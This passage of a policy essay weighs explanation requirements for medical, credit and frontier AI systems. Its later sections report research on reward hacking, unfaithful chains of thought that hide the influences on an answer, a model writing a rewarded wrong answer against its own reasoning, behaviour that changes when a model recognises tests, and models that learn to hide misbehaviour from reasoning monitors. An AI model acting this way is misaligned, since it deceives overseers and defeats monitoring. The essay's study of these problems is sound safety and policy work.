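They also scrambled layers of the network. This lowered its accuracy regardless of which map they were testing, so judging by accuracy alone would have made both methods look faithful. They conclude that developers should check how both the map and the accuracy change.

In one example, covering the area that the map marked as most important changed the map a great deal but left the prediction the same. Lago and colleagues treat this as a sign of higher faithfulness, but the unchanged prediction suggests the opposite, because the network evidently did not need that area. The map may have changed simply because the image had. Lago and colleagues do acknowledge that their measure of faithfulness rests on an assumption they still need to examine, because covering part of an image can reduce accuracy for several reasons.

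A bigger gap is the framework's lack of a pass mark. The group says that thresholds need a separate justification for each task and type of image. Until someone sets them, a company could report a very unfaithful map and still complete the scorecard correctly. A modest minimum would require that removing the highlighted areas lower the network's confidence faster than removing random ones. Regulators would also have to specify how to remove them, because black squares and attention masking gave very different results for breast MRI. The framework is not FDA policy, and the group did not test usefulness, which requires doctors.

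Elangovan and Ting make a simpler proposal, that a company claiming its device is explainable should name the attribution method in its submission and test again if it changes the method. Regulators should also check that hospitals are using the reviewed method. Otherwise a company could get clearance with Grad-CAM, then switch to LayerCAM and show doctors maps that no regulator had examined. Naming the method takes almost no effort. It doesn't show that the maps are faithful, but outside researchers need to know which method a device uses before they can test it.

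A heat map shows only where the evidence is, and testing cannot change that. Holm describes an "interpretability gap", in which doctors have to guess what the network found in the red area and tend to assume it was whatever they noticed themselves. A map that passes the tests is therefore more useful to a developer checking whether the network relies on shortcuts than to a doctor deciding about one patient.

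### Asking for something other than an attribution

Most borrowers want to know whether the lender made a mistake and what would get them approved, and they don't need to know how a model works.

*The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* distinguishes the main factors in a decision from the factors that decisively affect the result. A list of SHAP values gives the main factors, while a counterfactual gives the decisive ones by stating what change would have reversed the decision. The CJEU has suggested that a counterfactual could be a sufficient explanation. Counterfactuals don't depend on a reference group or an attribution method, so they avoid most of the disputes about SHAP.

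A regulator could stop lenders from picking whichever counterfactual suits them by requiring them to state, for each main factor, the smallest change that would have been enough by itself to get the loan approved. In the loan example, the notice would give one target each for card use, credit history and income. If no single change would have been enough, the lender would have to say so. The lender should also state how long the figures will remain valid, because it may raise its cut-off while the applicant is paying down the cards.

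In medicine, the same kind of statement can be dangerous. The pneumonia network would have predicted a lower risk for a patient if they had asthma. Nobody would mistake this for advice, but a doctor might mistake a similar statement about a drug for advice. If doctors had given the drug mainly to healthier patients, the network could predict a lower risk for anyone taking it, even if the drug did nothing. Credit is different because the lender's decision depends on the score.

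Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs themselves and see how the output changes. They compare this to a decision aid that doctors and expectant parents can use together when a baby may be born too early to survive. In lending, such a tool would let borrowers, rather than the lender, choose which changes to test. But competitors could work out the model by querying it repeatedly, so lenders would probably want to limit the number of queries.

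Applicants need to see the data to find mistakes in it. Suppose a credit file wrongly records a missed payment, and this is only the sixth most important factor in the decision. The error would not appear in a notice that gives four reasons, but it would appear in a list of the values the lender used. Few people would read a list of a thousand variables, so the lender could print the values behind its main reasons and supply the rest on request.

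Neither kind of information does much to reveal discrimination, because detecting it requires comparing many applicants. Examiners need access to the model to do this. In the COMPAS dispute, access could have settled whether the program used race as an input, but not whether it was fair, because a model can treat groups differently without using race directly. Examiners therefore also need to compare results. They can work in confidence, which protects trade secrets, but the work takes money and expertise, and a refused applicant can't make them look at a particular case.

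*Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) proposes "institutional explanations", which concern the organisation behind the software. Hatherley and colleagues say these tell doctors why they should trust the company, what it did to avoid bias and how it worked with the people who would use the system. This information is relevant when somebody has to take responsibility for a mistake. But the company writes it, so someone independent should check it.

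### Choosing a requirement by its purpose

The table compares the four proposals for each purpose that an explanation might serve.

| Purpose | Validation | Readable model | Tested attribution | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking one case | Gives the chance of an error but doesn't identify the errors | Good for short lists of data, unproven for scans | Helpful only if a trial with users shows it | What-if queries, mainly for data in tables |
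| Contesting a decision | Little help | Good if the person can see the formula and their data | Names the main factors, for one choice of comparison | The data used, and counterfactuals |
| Finding bias | Good if the tests compare groups | Shows which features count, but not which ones stand in for race | Can suggest what to investigate | Access for examiners |
| Assigning responsibility | Shows whether the maker tested the software for this use | Makes an error easier to trace | Weak | Records of what the software displayed |

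Attribution, the usual response to explanation requirements, is not the best choice in any row of the table. Its weakness is clearest when the purpose is to assign responsibility. Babic and colleagues point out that a modern system may contain several black boxes, so an investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each one. A record of the inputs, the software version and what appeared on the screen would at least show whether the doctor received a wrong prediction or overruled a correct one.

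The right requirement also depends on how much the software decides by itself. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A radiologist who has the scan can form an independent opinion without knowing how the software reached its result, but nobody is in a position to do so when the software issues the diagnosis alone.

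## Explanation requirements for frontier AI systems

The main laws on frontier AI (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available) require developers to publish documents, assess risks and report serious incidents. None requires a developer to explain why a model gave a particular answer. If legislators asked for explanations, developers would probably offer the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers, or tools that translate its internal activity into readable concepts. Like heat maps, both can look convincing without being faithful to how the model reached its answer, but researchers have some better ways to test them than they have for heat maps.

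### What the laws and bills require

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to write technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must evaluate the models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

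The documentation must cover the main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for and, "as applicable", the relevance of its different parameters. This is the closest the EU duties come to requiring information about a model's internals. But nobody could describe the relevance of billions of parameters one by one, and an account of the design doesn't explain any single output. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply. It lists transparency into a model's reasoning text as an example of an emerging safety measure, but signatories may choose other measures. If a bank builds a credit scoring system on a general-purpose model, Articles 13, 14 and 86 will apply to that system.

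California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the idea behind the law is for companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and for government bodies to check the companies' claims.

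SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company might well break the law if it announced that its model was safe because the model's reasoning text always revealed its plans, when the company's own tests showed otherwise. The ban is therefore a limited faithfulness requirement that covers only what a company chooses to say.

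New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a similar framework, according to Ziosi. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

Congress had not passed an equivalent by 4 December 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Its July version required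 model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

| | Documents | Evaluations | Explanation of outputs or internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, training data summary | Required for models with systemic risk | No, but the code lists readable reasoning as an optional measure |
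| SB 53 | Risk framework, report on each new model, incident reports | The developer chooses and summarises them | No |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Risk framework, incident reports | By government staff inside the companies | None reported |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Application for approval | By independent organisations | None reported |
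| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Model cards, risk framework, incident reports | By independent organisations | None reported |

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could still add a duty to explain. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have made this harder. The draft included a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

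The SAFE AI Act could lead to an explanation requirement without mentioning one. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation order companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The center might decide that people can't oversee a model whose reasoning they can't read. The bill's sponsors emphasise evidence of safety. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Celeste Maloy argues that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

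### FDA's paper on generative AI

Medical regulators are also moving towards testing what a system does. On 18 August 2026, FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about devices that use AI to produce new text, images or other content. On its page for the paper, FDA stresses that it is not guidance and does not propose any policy change. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

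The FDA is considering assessing generative devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, who sit exams and then work under supervision but aren't tested on every case they might meet. A device would first be tested on a set of benchmarks. The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device in a hospital without showing its output to the staff, or by having it talk to actors playing patients. Riskier devices would need more evidence.

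Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements that the benchmarks might cover, and explanation is not among them. Three are related to it: expressing the right degree of uncertainty, behaving consistently when the developer repeats or rewords a question, and communication, which includes automation bias. A device could do well on all ten if it recommended the right dose of insulin and gave a sound medical reason, even if that reason had nothing to do with how it chose the dose.

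The paper does discuss whether users can judge an output for themselves. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA links this to the existing exemption for software when a doctor can independently review the basis for its output. But a doctor can judge an output without reviewing its basis, for example by comparing a suggested diagnosis with the patient's test results. Patients are less able to make that comparison, and FDA is considering whether this makes software for patients riskier.

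Many of these devices will run on a model that another company built and can change. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the device maker would have to evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model. The model's developer could voluntarily give FDA a confidential file about the model. Innolitics' list of what FDA would like in that file includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and its safeguards, but no evidence about explanations. An update to the underlying model could make a device's written reasons less faithful even if the device maker changed nothing.

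A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive says of generative models that "we're moving past a place where you can really see completely under the hood", which may be why FDA is concentrating on performance. Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the proposed tests are ordinary verification and validation under new names, and objects that FDA hasn't discussed how developers should decide what counts as passing. Within FDA, Citeline's *US FDA Opinions Vary On AI’s Black Box Issues* reports that chief medical officer Hilary Marston thought a black box could be a problem because reviewers like to redo the analyses in applications. A written explanation wouldn't help them reproduce a result.

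### Reasoning text as an explanation

Language models answer hard questions better if they first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. This text is easy to read and looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, so regulators could be tempted to treat it as the explanation they have asked for.

Researchers can check part of this with a hint test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

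Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. After researchers add hints, it switches to the hinted answer on 24 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 8. Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, and the 8 switches to the two remaining options suggest that this happens about 4 times per option. So the hints probably caused about 20 of the 24 switches. If the model states in 5 of the chains of thought that it used the hint, the faithfulness score is 5 out of 20, or 25%.

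In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with six types of hint. Some were innocent, such as a user's suggestion, and others were improper, such as an answer the model appeared to have obtained without permission. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 25%, and DeepSeek's R1 averaged 39%. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than its faithful ones, so a reader couldn't assume that a detailed chain of thought was faithful.

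In another experiment, Chen and Benton's team trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six settings, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These models are several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. Even with newer models, the test detects only influences that the researchers planted, and most of the hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When a model had to do some work to get the answer from a hint, its chain of thought almost always showed that work.

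Later research has therefore asked the more practical question of whether someone reading the chain of thought could predict or detect what the model does. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, call this monitorability. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, they found that most of the frontier models they tested were fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so, and that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length. This doesn't contradict the finding that Claude's unfaithful answers were longer, because Guan's team compared different amounts of reasoning, whereas Chen and Benton's team compared answers from the same model at the same setting.

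During training, Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in 2026, gave an answer that contradicted its own reasoning. Anthropic's system card for the model (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) describes a mathematics problem on which the reasoning repeatedly concluded that the answer was 24. The model kept writing 48, a wrong answer that the training had rewarded. Someone who read only the reasoning would have expected the model to answer 24.

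Even chains of thought with a low score can help a developer find problems. If a chain of thought reveals an improper influence 25% of the time and the cases are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten cases will reveal it. However, the cases may not be independent. If a model never mentions one type of hint, reading more of its chains of thought won't reveal that hint's influence.

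Users may not see a model's raw chain of thought. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary. Testing the raw text doesn't show that the summary is faithful, so a regulator would need to know which one the developer tested.

### Looking inside the network

The other candidate is to examine the model's internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers, and each number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these concepts. It turns the list of numbers h into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the original numbers from them:

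f = ReLU(Wh + b), ĥ = Df + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt numbers and the second penalises active features, so only a few features represent each piece of text. To name a feature, researchers (or another language model) look at the passages that activate it most strongly. If the passages are all about bridges, they call it a bridge feature.

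Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, tested this method with the same idea that Adebayo and colleagues had used to test heat maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automatic scoring system still rated the resulting features about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. The usual measures of an autoencoder's quality were also broadly similar.

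One reply is that the random network still receives real text, and some of the structure of language survives when a network scrambles it. A feature that responds to the word "bridge" may therefore be real even in a random network, but it describes the input and not anything the network has learned. Another reply is that trained networks have more abstract features, such as one that responds to a concept in several languages, while the features of random networks respond mostly to individual words. This seems right, and it means the scoring system is partly at fault, because it rewards features that are easy to label even if they are trivial. But a regulator who received a list of well-labelled features still couldn't assume that they showed what the network had learned.

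*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) raised a more serious doubt. On artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features, the autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation but found only 9% of the features. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values did nearly as well as fully trained ones at producing interpretable features, and just as well at changing the model's behaviour.

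Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed some researchers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether the autoencoders helped detect concepts in a model's activity. Across 113 datasets, the autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over simpler methods. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was giving sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

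Developers nevertheless use such evidence in their system cards. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic looked for features that seemed to represent the idea of being tested. It then suppressed them to see whether the model behaved well only because it recognised tests. In some scenarios, this increased bad behaviour more than suppressing random features did. This is fairly good evidence, because the experiment could have produced the opposite result and it included a control.

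The Opus 4.6 system card also contains a weaker kind of evidence. Anthropic reports that features it associated with panic and anxiety were active when the model went back and forth between 24 and 48. These labels fit the model's frantic text, but features that respond to frantic text would be active whether or not they contributed to the model writing 48. Anthropic could test this by suppressing the features and checking whether the answer changed.

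### How far the comparison with heat maps holds

The table sets out the main similarities.

| | Heat map | Reasoning text | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reader sees | A bright area on a scan | A fluent argument | A list of named concepts |
| How it has looked convincing without being faithful | Some maps hardly changed when researchers scrambled the network | Detailed reasoning left out the hint that changed the answer | Random networks produced readable features |
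| How to test it | Remove the bright area | Plant a hint, or alter the text | Suppress or strengthen a feature |
| Weakness of the test | The altered scan may not look like a real one | It covers only the influences that researchers planted | A strong change can put the network in an unnatural state |

In all three cases, people are inclined to accept an explanation because it makes sense to them. This risk may be greater with text, because a doctor who sees a red patch on a heat map has to work out what it means, while a written explanation includes the interpretation. In an experiment by Kayser and colleagues, written explanations alone led doctors to rely too much on an AI, and adding a heat map reduced the effect. The AI was not a frontier model, so the result is only suggestive for frontier systems.

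There is also no agreed measure of how reliable an explanation is. A model could do badly on the hint test and well on monitorability, because a reader may be able to detect bad behaviour even if the model's written reasoning leaves out many small influences. An autoencoder could reproduce a network's activity accurately and still miss most of the real features. A company that can choose the measure can therefore influence the result, as with heat maps.

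Frontier developers also have an interest in what their explanations show, much as lenders do when they explain a refusal. A developer that wants to release a model would rather report reassuring features than alarming ones. A large autoencoder can have millions of features to choose from, and nobody outside the company can tell which ones it examined but didn't report. This is a reason to be careful, but it isn't evidence that any developer has been dishonest. Anthropic published both the Sonnet 4.5 result and the Opus 4.6 example, though neither was flattering.

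Finally, a law could require a method that researchers later abandon. In May 2024, Anthropic showed that sparse autoencoders could find millions of features in one of its commercial models. If a legislature had then required a list of such features for every new model, Google DeepMind's team would have had to keep producing them even after deciding, less than a year later, that its time was better spent elsewhere. Andrew Freedman, who runs an organisation called Fathom, said in a statement on the FRONTIER Act published by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He would rather rely on a market of independent verifiers, but they would also need to decide which tests to trust.

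### Where the comparison breaks down

A chain of thought can affect a model's answer because the model takes the text it has already written as input, whereas a heat map plays no part in the diagnosis. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this effect by cutting the chain of thought short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changed. On some tasks the answer often changed, and on others it mostly stayed the same.

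The text is therefore likely to be most informative on hard problems, where the model needs it as working memory. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and METR's results with harder clues support it. This is encouraging for safety, because many of the most dangerous things a model might do would require long and careful planning. But the text can be part of the computation and still omit something that determines the output, as it did for the model that kept writing 48, which had the right answer in its reasoning.

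Researchers can also intervene on a model's internals more precisely than on a scan, because changing a named feature tests a concept, while removing a patch from an X-ray tests only a location. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and held it at ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This advantage is limited, because a feature at that level is at least as unnatural as a black square on an X-ray, and Korznikov's team could change a model's behaviour just as well using autoencoders with random parts. An intervention is therefore convincing only if it works better than a random one of the same size.

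The last difference makes the frontier case harder because a language model can change if its developer uses the explanation in training, whereas a radiologist can look at a chest X-ray classifier's heat map without changing the classifier. Researchers have found that penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals can teach it to leave out the evidence and carry on misbehaving. A rule that rewarded sensible-looking reasoning text could accidentally cause the same problem. Developers would have a reason to train models to produce such text, which might then become a worse guide to what the models do.

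### Drafting a requirement

A legislature that wants explanations from frontier developers should first decide what they are for. In credit, the features that best explained a refusal were mostly not the ones an applicant should change, so one explanation could not both account for the decision and guide the applicant well. There is no similar study of frontier models, so applying the lesson to them is a judgement, but it seems a safe one because their explanations would have to serve even more varied purposes. A customer may want to challenge an answer, an investigator may want to reconstruct an accident, and a safety inspector may want to know whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

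The strongest evidence supports requiring a test that the explanation could fail. Heat maps that looked good did no better than an average mask, and random networks produced readable features. Researchers discovered these problems only by comparing the explanations with a baseline. For reasoning text, a developer could report how often the text revealed planted influences, including ones that the model had to work to use. For internal features, it could report whether suppressing a feature changed the model's behaviour more than suppressing a random one.

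Someone other than the developer should choose the influences to plant. This is a judgement based on incentives. According to Innolitics, FDA's paper similarly recommends that the graders of medical devices be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, even if the grader is a language model.

The law should also state the question to be answered and leave the method to technical standards that regulators can update. This is mainly a judgement, although it has some support from the fact that sparse autoencoders were only briefly the favoured method. Developers should repeat the test after each significant change to the model, since the results apply only to the version tested. The heat map studies give some support for this, because retraining a network often changed its maps.

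Regulators should avoid scoring reasoning text on how good it looks. There is experimental evidence that training against the content of reasoning can make it less revealing, but no evidence about what a legal requirement would do. A safer rule would require developers to keep the raw text, let inspectors read it, and disclose whether they trained the model on its content. Korbak and colleagues also want developers to measure how monitorable their models are and publish the results.

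Above all, a law should not treat a reassuring explanation as proof that a model is safe. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers depend on some improper influence, that its reasoning reveals the influence in 25% of those cases, and that there are no false alarms. If the reasoning for one answer looks clean, the chance of improper influence falls only from 10% to 7.7% (0.075 divided by 0.975). If the reasoning revealed 90% of such cases, the chance would fall to 1.1%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a model in ordinary use, because a hint test measures only planted influences. But if the reasoning describes a plan to cheat, the developer has good reason to investigate even if the faithfulness score is low. A rule could therefore require developers to act on alarming explanations without letting them use reassuring ones to skip other tests.
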